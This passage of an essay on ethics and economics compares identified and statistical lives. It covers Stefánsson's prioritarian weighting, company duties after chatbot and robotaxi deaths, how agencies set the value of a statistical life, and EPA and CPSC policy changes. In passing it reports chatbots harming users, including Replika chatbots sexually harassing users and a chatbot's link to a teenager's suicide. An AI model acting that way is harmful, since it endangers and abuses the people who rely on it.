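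Favoring patients at high risk might also seem to give health services a reason to wait until people are gravely ill instead of screening them and treating them early. Sinclair replies that everyone who really is at high risk has priority, including people no doctor has noticed yet, and screening is how to find them. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company should look for vulnerable users before they reach a crisis.

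### When each extra chance is worth less

Stefánsson offers a more precise defense. He argues that the same increase in someone's chance of survival usually matters more when that chance starts low, just as a first pair of shoes is worth more to its owner than a fourth. In his illustration, a survival chance of *p* has a moral value of √*p*.

Cutting one person's risk of death from 100% to 0% saves one life on average, and so does cutting a hundred people's risk from 1% to 0%. If the moral value of a survival chance is its square root, the first is a gain of 1. In the second, each person's chance of survival rises from 0.99 to 1. Since √0.99 is about 0.995, each person gains about 0.005, for a total of about 0.5. The single rescue is therefore worth about twice as much. Twice is also the limit under the square root, so a rescue could never justify giving up more than two expected lives. Contractualists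 who compare complaints one at a time have no such limit, while Daniels allows no extra deaths.

| People helped | Survival chance before | Survival chance after | Gain in moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trapped miner | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 100 people in little danger | 99% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 100 people in more danger | 80% | 81% | 0.56 |
| 100 people in great danger | 50% | 51% | 0.70 |
| Anthony's 4 companions | 0% | 25% | 2.00 |
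| 1 million doomed people | 0% | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Every option in the table saves one life on average. The rescue's advantage shrinks when the other people are in more danger. Stefánsson thinks this is right, because a poor country with high death rates should be less willing than a rich one to spend money on dialysis when that money could save more lives elsewhere.

Stefánsson's view favors Anthony's companions, and he accepts verdicts of this kind because he is defending priority for people at high risk, which all five men are. The result in the last row is harder to accept. Giving a million doomed people a one-in-a-million chance each would be worth a thousand certain rescues, even though it would have a 37% chance of saving nobody if the chances are independent. A different curve could give a smaller number, but as long as each extra bit of chance is worth less than the one before,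 helping the million would still be worth more than one certain rescue. Stefánsson suggests that people who dislike this could combine his view with a limit on adding up tiny benefits.

The philosopher Nir Eyal uses an example from the Blitz to raise another problem. A streetlamp left on by mistake is making one house a target. Turning it off would be expensive, and the bombs would then hit some other house in the crowded city. Stefánsson's view implies that it is worth paying something to turn off the lamp because this spreads the danger more evenly, even though just as many people would die. He admits that this may seem counterintuitive.

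Another objection to Stefánsson's theory concerns a rescuer who has time to reach only one of two lifeboats, one with four people and one with a single person. With the square root, the best choice is a lottery that gives the four a 94% chance, but most people would simply save them. To reduce this problem, Stefánsson suggests that survival chances may become more valuable again close to certainty, so that going from 99% to 100% could matter more than going from 59% to 60%. If that last percentage point were worth more than a hundredth of a full rescue, helping the hundred people in little danger would be better than saving the trapped miner. He doesn't say how much it is worth, so his theory leaves the comparison open.

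The residents of the hypothetical city are much closer to certain survival than those hundred people. For vulnerable users, the chatbot lowers the chance of surviving the risks it affects for a year from 99.999% to 99.99%. Stefánsson's priority for people near death gives these users almost no extra weight, because with the square root, a given change in survival chance counts less than 0.01% more for them than for their neighbors. The total number of deaths therefore decides the matter, and the city should allow the chatbot, although the ex ante rule would ban it once someone could identify those users.

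### Nobody can rescue the dead

In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia, died after Oregon's public insurance program refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. Rulli and Millum describe the televised outrage as an example of the urge to save identifiable people. But after Coby died, paying for transplants could help only future patients, whom nobody could name. The legislature eventually chose instead to extend basic care to more people, who were also statistical lives.

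Elaine Herzberg and Adam Raine are already dead, so no argument about rescue or fair chances can favor one policy over another for their sake. The people a safety rule would protect and the people a robotaxi ban would endanger are all statistical lives. Only the first group resembles a victim in the news, but that resemblance doesn't make its members easier to rescue.

A teenager who is telling a chatbot that he plans to kill himself is an identified person in danger, even if the company knows him only by an account number. Rulli and Millum accept a duty of easy rescue, which requires people to prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. They add that some professionals have stronger duties. Psychiatrists, for example, must warn people whom a patient threatens, even if that means breaking confidentiality.

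A chatbot company is not a psychiatrist, but the weaker duty already seems to cover offering a hotline number or stopping a dangerous reply. Alerting a parent is a harder case because, although it is easy for the company, false alarms could discourage other users from confiding in anyone.

### Responsibility for what a chatbot says

A past death can make it reasonable to ask who did wrong. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that chatbot companies cannot excuse themselves by saying they cannot predict what a language model will say to each user. They use a minimal account of responsibility, on which people are to blame for a harm if a reasonably careful person could have foreseen that general kind of harm and taken steps to reduce the risk.

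The title refers to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a 1774 novel that people blamed for a series of suicides. Goethe couldn't watch how his readers responded or change the copies they had already bought. Makers of online games have more control, because they can study players' behavior and update the rules. Chatbot companies can monitor conversations as they happen and alter the chatbot at any time. Replika's maker, for instance, cut back erotic role-play after its chatbots sexually harassed users.

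Voinea and colleagues also blame deliberate design choices. They regard a conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, which people can enjoy while knowing that the character isn't real. But this is harder to remember when the chatbot recalls earlier conversations, flatters its user and says it missed her, especially if the app looks like the one she uses to text her friends. Companies can foresee that some users, particularly teenagers, will come to rely on the chatbot as they would on a person. A notice that everything is made up may not offset features that make the character seem real.

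This account makes OpenAI's complaint that Adam Raine broke its rules look weak, because anyone could foresee that some teenagers would break them. It is less useful for settling whether the company is to blame for his death. If a company carelessly exposes a user to danger but he would have died anyway, it is at fault for the risk but not for the death. OpenAI and the Raines disagree about whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

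Robotaxi crashes are usually easier to judge. It is hard to see what a careful company would have done differently in Waymo's Dallas crash. Cruise's failure to mention the dragging in its early accounts would have been wrong even if the crash had been unavoidable.

### What a company owes the family

A company that wrongly causes a death owes the victim's family something it doesn't owe strangers, even if its product saves lives elsewhere. A surgeon who has saved a hundred patients still has to answer to the family of one who died because he operated drunk.

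Money can pay for a funeral or replace a parent's income, though it can't help the person who died or fully make up for the loss. A family may also want an apology or, like Matthew Raine, a full account of what happened. None of this requires stopping other people from using the product. Cruise could have compensated the woman it injured and kept its cars on the road if regulators had still trusted the company.

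Deaths that are nobody's fault are harder. There is a reasonable case for making a robotaxi company pay for them as a form of insurance, because it profits from putting cars on the road and can spread the cost across its passengers. But that case doesn't depend on the company being to blame. It would be strange to limit such insurance to robotaxis, since a family that loses someone in a blameless crash between human drivers suffers just as much.

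### Fixing a known fault

A company can also learn from a death that its product has a fault. If it could easily fix the fault but doesn't, it is more to blame for a second death than for the first, because it can no longer say that it didn't know. Voinea and colleagues argue that monitoring creates a duty to act, and that companies must try to prevent failures they know can recur. On their account, a company is also responsible for dangers that a careful company would have anticipated, so it can't excuse itself by failing to monitor.

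However, the second victim's life is not worth more than the first's, or more than that of someone who dies in a fire. Suppose a city can afford either to test chatbots for the failure that killed a named teenager, which would save one life a year, or to install smoke alarms, which would save three. The teenager's death is no reason for the city to choose the tests. But the chatbot's maker has to fix its own product, and it couldn't meet that obligation by buying smoke alarms for the city.

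A death could also be evidence that the fault is common and that the tests would save five lives rather than one. Penalizing the company could make its competitors more careful. Both are good reasons to act, but they depend on how many future deaths the city can prevent, and each of those deaths counts the same as any other.

The duty to fix a fault can also conflict with the interests of people the product protects. Suppose that one of the city's 2 annual robotaxi deaths comes from a fault that will take six months to fix. If the cars keep running, the city can expect 1.5 robotaxi deaths over the year, 1 before the repair and 0.5 after it. If the company withdraws them during the repair, the city can expect 5.5 deaths, 5 caused by human drivers in the first six months and 0.5 by the repaired robotaxis in the second. Withdrawing the cars would avoid repeating a known failure, but the city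 could expect 4 more deaths.

Some people would still want the cars withdrawn because they think it is worse for a company to kill someone through a known fault than to let human drivers kill several others. This objection is about the company's conduct, and anyone who makes it would have to say how many extra deaths it can justify.

Chatbot companies usually have less drastic options, such as restricting some conversations or moving users to a safer model. If grave harm keeps recurring despite serious efforts to prevent it, Voinea and colleagues think a company may have to withdraw the product. They would weigh the remaining risk against the chatbot's benefits and the availability of safer alternatives. In the city, withdrawing the chatbot would lead to 8 more deaths a year, so by this test the company should first try restricting it for the users it endangers.

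## How governments put a money value on a statistical life

Counting expected deaths is enough to choose between two safety programs with the same budget, such as chatbot tests and smoke alarms, but not to decide whether either is worth funding, because that depends on what else the money could buy. To judge that, government economists estimate what a slightly lower risk of death is worth to the people who face it, much as Schelling proposed.

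### From $900 to $9 million

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for a stated benefit, here a small cut in the risk of death. In an example from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, CPSC (2024), 10,000 people would each pay $900 to lower their risk of dying in a given year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $9 million, and they could expect one fewer death. The value per statistical life (VSL) is therefore $9 million. Dividing one person's willingness to pay by the cut in her risk gives the same answer:

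VSL = $900 ÷ (1/10,000) = $9 million

CPSC (2026) has since withdrawn the guidance containing this example, which also set a separate value for children, but the arithmetic is standard.

The VSL is a rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk. The economists Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) stress in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that it is not the value of a human life. Someone in the example who would pay $900 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death may not own anything close to $9 million, and she wouldn't agree to die in exchange for it.

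In the hypothetical city, robotaxis cut each resident's annual risk by 8 in a million. At a VSL of $14.2 million, this reduction is worth about $114 a year to each resident, or $114 million a year to the whole city. If the switch costs less than that and has no other drawbacks, it passes a cost-benefit test.

### Evidence from wages and surveys

Economists estimate willingness to pay partly from the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs. Suppose one of two otherwise identical warehouse jobs carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death and pays $1,000 more a year. A worker who is just willing to take the riskier job has a VSL of $10 million.

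Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers use regression, a statistical method that estimates how pay varies with risk while holding other recorded differences constant. It can't correct for unrecorded differences. A worker with few alternatives may have to accept a job that is both dangerous and badly paid, which makes it look as if workers demand little extra money for danger. People who take risky jobs may also mind risk less than others.

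Markets for dangerous work have long had critics, including the economist Peter Dorman. *Horseshoe theory meets cost-benefit analysis* (2026), a statistician's blog post, endorses Dorman's arguments and complains that researchers adjust for too few differences between workers. It also accuses them of running many regressions and stopping when the answer looks reasonable. The statistician still considers putting lives and dollars on the same scale a useful starting point for allocating resources.

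The other method is to ask people directly how much they would pay to avoid a risk. Surveys can cover risks that people aren't paid to take, such as air pollution, and can include people who don't work. But respondents don't actually pay anything, and their answers often vary too little with the size of the risk. If people would pay $100 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same $100 to avoid twice that risk, their VSL is $10 million by the first answer and $5 million by the second. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) suggest in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* that the risks in these surveys may be too small to mean much to respondents.

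The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, combined results from both methods. Its *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* reports that the choice between surveys and wages or other observed behavior made no significant difference. This is only somewhat reassuring, because researchers sometimes discard estimates that look too high or too low.

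### Current values

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still relies on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 of them based on wages. They range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) uses an average of $10.7 million and acknowledges that the studies may contain large measurement errors and reflect outdated attitudes to risk.

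The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses only wage studies. In March 2026, it updated the figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) combines wage studies with surveys. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives its latest figures.

| Source | Population | VSL | Dollars of |
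|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | United States | $10.7 million | 2022 |
| DOT | United States | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| HHS | United States | $14.1 million (range $6.6 million to $21.5 million) | 2025 |
| OECD | United States | $8.5 million | 2022 |
| OECD | European Union | $8.4 million | 2022 |
| OECD | OECD members | $7.1 million | 2022 |
| OECD | World | $2.7 million | 2022 |

The American agencies' values are closer than the table suggests, because a 2022 dollar bought more than a 2025 dollar. When CPSC converted the values to 2022 dollars and incomes, it got $11.0 million for EPA, $12.5 million for DOT and $12.3 million for HHS. The OECD's figure for the United States is still well below all three. It comes from a 2025 analysis of 277 studies in 49 countries, which used only estimates from 2009 onward for its recommended values and gave more precise ones more weight.

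DOT's value has risen 56% since 2012, when it was $9.1 million. The whole increase comes from adjustments for inflation and higher incomes, not from new evidence about how much people will pay for safety.

### Why identity doesn't matter to the calculation

To put a money value on expected deaths, an analyst needs only their number and the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is based on how much people value a small change in their own risk of death, as they report it or show it by their choice of job. They make these valuations without knowing whether they will be the ones to die. The OECD therefore describes the VSL as the value a population places on avoiding the death of an "unidentified individual."

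Under DOT's method, a safety rule that would prevent one death a year like Elaine Herzberg's has a benefit of $14.2 million a year. Her name and photograph don't affect the calculation, and her death affects it only if it changes the estimate of how many such deaths the rule would prevent.

The usual method also leaves out most of the features that make people fear a risk. EPA lists eight, including whether the risk is voluntary, new, controllable or man-made. Slovic used much the same features to explain public alarm about unfamiliar technology. Studies generally find that voluntariness, control and responsibility affect how much people value safety, but they disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. EPA therefore makes no adjustment for them. A government that valued robotaxi safety this way would count a death caused by software the same as one caused by a drunk driver.

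### What happens when death is likely

The VSL works for small risks. Economists use a standard formula to show what happens when a person's risk is large:

VSL = [u(alive) − u(dead)] / [(1 − p) × u′(alive) + p × u′(dead)]

Here *p* is her probability of dying during the period, such as a year. Utility, *u*, measures how much she values an outcome: u(alive) is the utility of surviving with her present wealth, and u(dead) is the utility of dying and leaving that wealth to others. The terms u′(alive) and u′(dead) are the extra utility from one more dollar in each case.

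The numerator is the utility she would lose by dying, and the denominator is the utility an extra dollar gives her on average, given that she may not live to spend it. A small cut in *p* raises her expected utility by the cut times the numerator, while paying for it lowers it by the payment times the denominator. The most she would pay is the amount at which the gain and the loss are equal, and dividing that amount by the cut in risk gives the formula.

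Money is usually more useful to someone who is alive, so u′(dead) is smaller than u′(alive). As *p* approaches 1, the denominator shrinks toward u′(dead) and the VSL rises. Suppose an extra dollar gives a woman 1 unit of utility if she lives and 0.1 if she dies, and dying would reduce her utility by 14 million units.

| Her probability of dying | Average worth of a dollar to her | VSL |
|---|---|---|
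| 0.01% | 1.00 | $14.0 million |
| 1% | 0.99 | $14.1 million |
| 50% | 0.55 | $25.5 million |
| 90% | 0.19 | $73.7 million |
| 99% | 0.109 | $128.4 million |

In every row, she has the same amount to lose by dying. Her VSL rises only because she is less likely to live to use her money. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, called this the dead-anyway effect.

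These values are rates for a tiny further cut in risk, so they overstate what anyone could pay for a larger one. At the rate in the last row, lowering her risk by one percentage point would be worth about $1.3 million, which most people don't have. Each remaining dollar would matter more to her as she spent, so the rate she would pay would fall long before she reached that amount.

For everyday risks, the effect is negligible. The chatbot's vulnerable users face ten times their original risk, but this would raise their VSL by less than 0.01% with the numbers above. The effect matters for a trapped miner or a patient with a deadly disease, and it gives an economic explanation for some of the large sums people would spend on rescue.

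A patient who might die would pay a great deal to survive because money may soon be useless to him. That is a poor reason for the government to spend as much, since taxpayers who will probably live have many other uses for the money. Pratt and Zeckhauser thought that society already spent too much on concentrated risks, such as treating people after they fall ill, and too little on prevention. They proposed basing spending on what a rational person without insurance would want before knowing how much risk she would face or how wealthy she would be.

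Breyer and Felder disputed part of the explanation. In *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2005), they discuss how the dead-anyway effect depends on money being worth less to a person in death than in life. In the abstract of an earlier version, *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), they point out that this reasoning assumes no markets for annuities and life insurance. Someone who cares about her heirs could use these products to move money between the two outcomes until a dollar was worth the same to her in both. A higher *p* would then no longer shrink the denominator for that reason. She would have to arrange this before the danger arose, so a miner already trapped by a roof collapse could not do it.

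### How learning who is at risk changes the answer

Most cost-benefit analyses treat everyone as facing the same small risk. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found that when analysts learn that some people face more risk than others, the money value of a policy can change even though social welfare, which they define as the sum of everyone's expected utility, stays the same.

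Suppose one of 10,000 workers will die unless their employer installs a $10 million safety system. Nobody knows which worker it will be, so each faces a 1-in-10,000 risk. If each would pay $1,400 to remove that risk, together they would pay $14 million. That is more than the system costs, so it is worth installing.

Then a medical test shows that only Maria is in danger. The other 9,999 workers would now pay nothing to protect themselves. Maria would pay everything she owns, which is $500,000. The system would still save one life for $10 million, but it now fails the cost-benefit test by $9.5 million.

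The analyst could instead ask how much money Maria would accept to go without the system. If she faces certain death, perhaps no amount would be enough, and the system would pass at any price. Economists call the most she would pay for the system the compensating variation, and the least she would accept to go without it the equivalent variation. The two amounts are usually similar for small risks, but here they lead to opposite decisions.

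Information can also raise willingness to pay. Suppose each patient in a group has a 50% chance of dying, and a drug would lower everyone's risk by the same tiny amount. With the numbers in the last table, their average VSL is $25.5 million. If a test shows that half of them have a 10% chance of dying and the other half 90%, the average rises to about $44.5 million, even though the drug would save the same number of lives.

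The effect of the information depends on whether it concerns people's original risks or how much the policy would change them, and on which measure of value the analyst uses. Hammitt and Treich conclude that cost-benefit analysis doesn't systematically favor identified people over statistical ones. They suggest that politics may explain why public decisions often seem to favor identified people.

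Agencies mostly avoid the problem by multiplying expected deaths by the same average value of a statistical life, whatever they know about who is at risk. By this method, preventing 8 deaths a year with the chatbot in the hypothetical city is worth about $114 million a year, whether or not anyone has identified the vulnerable users.

### One value for rich and poor

According to the OECD, income affects willingness to pay more than any other factor does. The formula suggests why. A poor woman has urgent uses for an extra dollar, so u′(alive) is high and her VSL is low, even if she has as much to lose by dying as a rich woman does. The difference in their VSLs may therefore reflect how much each needs money rather than how much each values her life.

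American agencies nevertheless use one value for everyone in the country. EPA's scientific advisers supported raising the VSL as incomes grow over time, but not varying it with income differences between people. EPA also reports a concern that adjusting for population characteristics could "imply support for variation in protection from environmental risks." HHS values a statistical life at $14.1 million in 2026 and $15.6 million in 2035 because it expects Americans to be richer by then, but it does not adjust for the much larger income differences among Americans today.

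In terms of economic efficiency, a uniform value can hurt poor people when they have to pay for the protection themselves. Suppose a rule adds $100 to the price of a car and lowers the owner's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. At DOT's value, the benefit is worth $142. A driver whose own VSL is $5 million would value it at $50 and would rather keep the $100 for food or rent. But the uniform value benefits her if a factory's shareholders pay to clean the air she breathes.

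Agencies also usually give a dollar of cost the same weight whoever pays it. Economists could instead give more weight to a poor person's dollar, as part of a broader measure of social welfare. The economist Kenkel notes that cost-benefit analysts have long disagreed over whether to use this approach or ordinary efficiency, and that the question came up again when the White House revised its guidance in 2023. The government rescinded the revision in January 2025 (*Guidance Is Not Enough*, 2025).

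The OECD recommends different values of a statistical life for different countries, in proportion to national income per person, so a country with half the income gets half the value. Its average for low- and middle-income countries is about $1 million, compared with $7.1 million for OECD members. A chatbot that prevented one death in a rich country and caused six in poor ones would have a net benefit of about $1.1 million by these figures. The OECD allows a common value for some policies that affect several countries, such as those of the European Union, but most studies of climate change still vary the value with income.

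That result would horrify many people who accept a lower VSL as a guide to what a poor country should spend on its own safety. A country that uses the VSL as a spending guide is comparing two things the same people could have, such as cleaner air or better schools, whereas the calculation behind that result lets a benefit to rich people make up for killing poor people.

Even with a uniform value, the benefits and harms may fall on different people. In the city, the chatbot is worth about $128 a year to each ordinary resident and costs each vulnerable user about $1,278. The total is positive, but nobody has to compensate the vulnerable users. Contractualists would object that no sum of small benefits to others justifies that burden.

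Other critics, such as the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling in *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000), appeal to rights. A company can't defend killing a named person by showing that the profits exceeded $14 million. It isn't obvious why that defense should become acceptable when the company doesn't know whom it will kill.

One answer is that a ban on every risk would rule out driving, medicine and electricity. The OECD's answer is that governments put a value on lives whether or not they write it down. A city that refuses to spend $5 million on a guardrail that would save one life has treated that life as worth less than $5 million. If it spends $50 million to save one life elsewhere, it could have saved more people with the same money. An explicit VSL makes such inconsistencies visible. But it doesn't answer Heinzerling's question about rights, since a consistent price could still let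 a company impose risks on people who never agreed to them.

### The EPA stops pricing health benefits

On January 12, 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Fine particles, or PM2.5, are specks of soot and other matter small enough to enter the lungs. Both pollutants contribute to heart and lung disease and early death. For decades, preventing those deaths had accounted for most of the measured benefits of federal regulation.

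EPA (2026) announced the change in its economic analysis of a rule on gas-burning turbines, arguing that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision." It said the health effects had become harder to estimate as the air got cleaner, particularly in places that already met national standards. It also criticized its practice of assigning an average benefit to each ton of pollution cut, since a ton does more harm near a city than in a desert. EPA said it would leave out the money values until it had enough confidence in its models.

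EPA still reported costs in dollars, estimating that the turbine rule would save companies between $34 million and $87 million from 2025 to 2032, at a 3% discount rate. It reported nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, in tons and described their health effects only in words. A reader could not tell from this how many lives to weigh against the savings, let alone what dollar value to put on those lives.

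EPA spokeswoman Brigit Hirsch told the Associated Press that not monetizing health effects "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" them (AP, carried by Newsday). An agency can in principle consider health effects without monetizing them, and the law may allow it. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that EPA must consider both costs and benefits but that the courts haven't required any particular method. He added that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to express both in money (Michigan Public, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026).

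Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, replied to EPA point by point. They say its earlier analyses did report uncertainty, including ranges, alternative assumptions and the results of consulting experts. EPA's own guidelines recommend giving a best estimate along with a range. Hubbell and Krupnick add that national standards don't mark a safe level of pollution, because studies continue to find deaths at levels below them. They also see no reason to exclude health benefits when a rule mainly targets another pollutant. The 55 mph speed limit of 1974, for example, was meant to save fuel but also saved lives.

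Their strongest argument is that compliance costs are uncertain too. Companies often find cheaper ways to comply than regulators expect, yet the EPA continued to estimate those costs in dollars. Leaving out only the uncertain benefits biases the comparison toward weaker rules.

Hubbell has a stake in this, since he led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for estimating these benefits. EPA also has a point about precision. In 2024 it advertised that a stricter PM2.5 standard would prevent "up to 4,500 premature deaths" and yield up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. At $10.7 million each, 4,500 deaths come to about $48 billion, so the $46 billion figure probably depended heavily on a VSL that could easily be several million dollars too high or too low. But this is a reason to publish a range, as HHS does, and even the bottom of HHS's range, $6.6 million, is far above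 zero.

The consequences are larger for rules on power plants. In September 2026, EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on their greenhouse gases. A fact sheet from EPA (2026) put the savings at up to $310 billion, a figure that leaves out any deaths the repeal would cause. Two months later, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, estimated that the health benefits lost through the repeal alone were worth more than twice the savings. It also estimated that the repeal, together with finished and proposed rollbacks of vehicle standards, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year. These are model estimates, and nobody will ever be able to identify the individual victims.

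## How cost-benefit analysis counts the deaths of children

American agencies normally use the same value per statistical life (VSL) for children as for adults, although the number is based on the choices adults make about small risks to themselves. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates products such as cribs and toys, doubled the value for children, but it reversed the decision less than two years later. The choice of value matters because most of the new chatbot laws concern minors, and a safeguard that fails a cost-benefit test at the adult value may pass at twice that value.

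### Whose willingness to pay?

Economists usually treat each person as the best judge of her own welfare, so they value safety by what the people at risk would give up for it. This doesn't work for children, who don't take dangerous jobs for higher pay. The law also keeps them from making most other risky choices that economists study in adults, such as driving and smoking. They have little money of their own, and a toddler can't express a preference about risk.

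A few researchers have asked children what they would pay to reduce a risk. *Valuing Reductions in Fatal Risks to Children* (Raich, Baxter and colleagues, 2018), a review commissioned by CPSC, describes a survey in Naples that asked 370 people aged 7 to 19 how much of their pocket money they would spend to reduce a risk from asthma. Their answers passed several checks, but the amounts did not rise in proportion to the size of the risk reduction. Pocket money is also a poor guide to what a child's safety is worth, since parents control nearly everything a family spends.

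Analysts therefore rely on adults. They sometimes survey the general public about protecting children, but they usually survey parents about their own. Parents know their children well and already decide which helmets to buy and which activities to forbid. Much of the money they spend on safety would otherwise have been spent on the child in other ways.

Analysts who use adults' preferences must decide how far to defer to the family. Raich and colleagues discuss a regulation that would make a toy safer but more expensive. Some outsiders would weigh safety against price as the family does. More protective outsiders might want to ban the toy even though the family would rather buy it and accept the risk. Counting the wishes of protective outsiders can make a rule pass a cost-benefit test it would otherwise fail, and surveys can't easily separate the two attitudes.

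### Five publications and four surveys

Raich and colleagues looked for studies that used the same method to value risks to children and adults, because any gap between a study of children and an unrelated study of adults might come from a difference in method. Robinson, Raich and Hammitt (2019) developed the review into a journal article, *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions*.

CPSC took five publications from this work: Alberini and Ščasný (2011), Dickie and Gerking (2006), Gerking, Dickie and Veronesi (2014), Hammitt and Haninger (2010), and Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo (2018). In all five, researchers asked people about hypothetical choices.

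| Publication | Who answered | Risk of death from | Child's value ÷ adult's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberini and Ščasný | 1,906 parents in Milan | Respiratory illness, cancer, road accidents | 1.2 |
| Dickie and Gerking | Parents in Hattiesburg, Mississippi | Skin cancer | 2.3 |
| Gerking, Dickie and Veronesi | The same Hattiesburg survey | Skin cancer | 1.6 or 2.9 |
| Hammitt and Haninger | 2,018 adults across the United States | Pesticides in food | 2.0 |
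| Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo | 1,000 adults in France | Pesticides in food | 2.8 |

CPSC took 2 as the approximate midpoint. Raich and colleagues had given the range as 1.2 to 3.0 because they used slightly different estimates from the two food surveys.

The Hattiesburg survey shows how much the ratio of child to parent values can depend on how researchers analyze the same answers. Parents considered buying sun lotions that would reduce the risk of skin cancer for themselves or their child. To cut the risk of death by 1 in 10,000, they would pay $19.63 a year for themselves and $31.61 for the child, a ratio of 1.6. But lotion used today prevents a cancer that might not appear for decades. When the researchers adjusted for this delay, the amounts rose to $28.04 and $81.05, a ratio of 2.9.

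People came close to offering twice as much for twice the risk reduction only in the two food surveys. Those surveys produced ratios of 2.0 and 2.8, so relying on them alone would not have lowered CPSC's multiplier.

A more serious difficulty is that people may pay extra to protect anyone else in the family, not just children. Kniesner and Viscusi, in *A Tale of the Tails* (2024), point out that in one analysis of the French survey, people valued a child's safety at 2.6 times their own, but another adult's safety at 2.5 times their own, so almost none of the premium was for being a child. In the American food survey, by contrast, most of the premium was for being a child. Raich and colleagues report that people valued a child's safety at about 1.6 times that of another adult in the household.

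CPSC compared children with the person answering because the usual adult VSL measures what people would pay to protect themselves. That makes the ratio easy to apply, but it doesn't treat children and adults alike. An agency that counts what parents would pay to protect their children could also count what people would pay to protect their spouses, which would raise the adult value.

The evidence is particularly thin for teenagers. The Hattiesburg survey covered children aged 2 to 12. Robinson and colleagues found two surveys in which the value of protecting a child fell as the child got older, and two in which age made no clear difference. An asthma survey by Blomquist and colleagues implied a VSL of $19.9 million for a 4-year-old but less than $9 million for a 15-year-old, within its range for adults. Raich and colleagues set the asthma survey aside because the parents and the other adults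 came from different samples. If the value generally falls with age in this way, there may be little reason to apply a premium to the teenagers in the chatbot cases.

### Car seats, bicycle helmets and family cars

Economists can also study what parents do. A parent who knowingly spends $100 a year in money and trouble on a car seat that cuts her child's annual risk of death by 1 in 50,000 must value the child's statistical life at $5 million or more.

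Kniesner and Viscusi summarize four such studies, with values in 2022 dollars. A 1991 study of car seats found a VSL of only $1.4 million for children under 5, even after adding the cost of raising a child. In 1996, Blomquist and colleagues found $6.4 million to $11.5 million for children in car seats, and $3.8 million to $17.2 million for adults who wore seat belts. The child range falls within the adult range, so the study can't show whose safety people valued more.

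The other two studies estimated the ratio of a child's value to an adult's. The ratio was 0.7 based on purchases of bicycle helmets and 1 based on purchases of cars. But the helmet study assumed that every helmet lasts four years. If children's helmets last two years and adults' last eight, the child's value is higher than the adult's. The car study assumed a rate at which the VSL rises with income, and a different rate could raise or lower the ratio.

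This evidence is inconclusive. Parents may not know how much a helmet reduces the risk, and they can't buy slightly more or less of one. The helmet study advises against using its results to make policy, and Robinson and colleagues left the evidence on both helmets and cars out of their range. Kniesner and Viscusi generally trust behavior more than surveys, yet they too conclude that the evidence from behavior is mixed.

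### CPSC doubles the value for children

In 2022 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued a safety standard for the cords on custom window blinds, which can strangle young children. In a 2023 article for the Cato Institute, Kniesner and Viscusi wrote that the cords cause about nine deaths a year, and that at the usual value of a statistical life (VSL) the benefits of the standard fell far short of its costs. CPSC used a single VSL in its main analysis but also tried doubling and tripling it for children. The benefits came close to the costs only when the value was tripled.

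In March 2023, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the value of a statistical life (VSL) for children as a general policy. It published the final guidance on April 18, 2024, setting the VSL at $13.0 million for adults and $26.0 million for anyone under 18, in 2023 dollars.

The agency gave two reasons. The first was survey evidence. CPSC admitted that there were few good studies, but argued that doubling the value was more accurate than assuming that parents value their children's safety no more than their own. The second was its mission. Congress has told CPSC to give special attention to children, and the agency thought that Americans plainly share this priority, citing the money they spend on baby-proofing and the rules for childproof medicine caps and daycare centers.

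Lisa Robinson, who had helped write both reviews, asked CPSC which kind of reason it was relying on. Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to measure what people would pay. A legal duty to protect children may be a good reason to adopt a rule whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs, but it isn't evidence that the benefits are larger. CPSC answered that it was using both frameworks, which doesn't solve this problem.

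Robinson supported giving children a different value "at least in sensitivity analysis," meaning as a check on the main result. Her own article had recommended going no further than that until there was more research. She also objected to the "cliff" at 18, because it seemed unrealistic that the value of someone's safety should halve at that age. CPSC replied that the evidence was too weak to support a separate value for each age, and that there are often too few past deaths to predict how many people of each age a rule would save.

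Kniesner and Viscusi opposed any premium. They called the surveys "a very slim empirical foundation" and noted that half of them came from Europe. The surveys also mostly concerned cancer and other illnesses, while window cords cause sudden injuries. CPSC answered that dropping the Italian and French studies would raise the midpoint to 2.25, so including them was the cautious choice. It added that it regulates slower dangers too, such as lead in toys. Kniesner and Viscusi report that the Milan survey found a premium for children of 40% for road crashes and zero for cancer, which gives CPSC some support.

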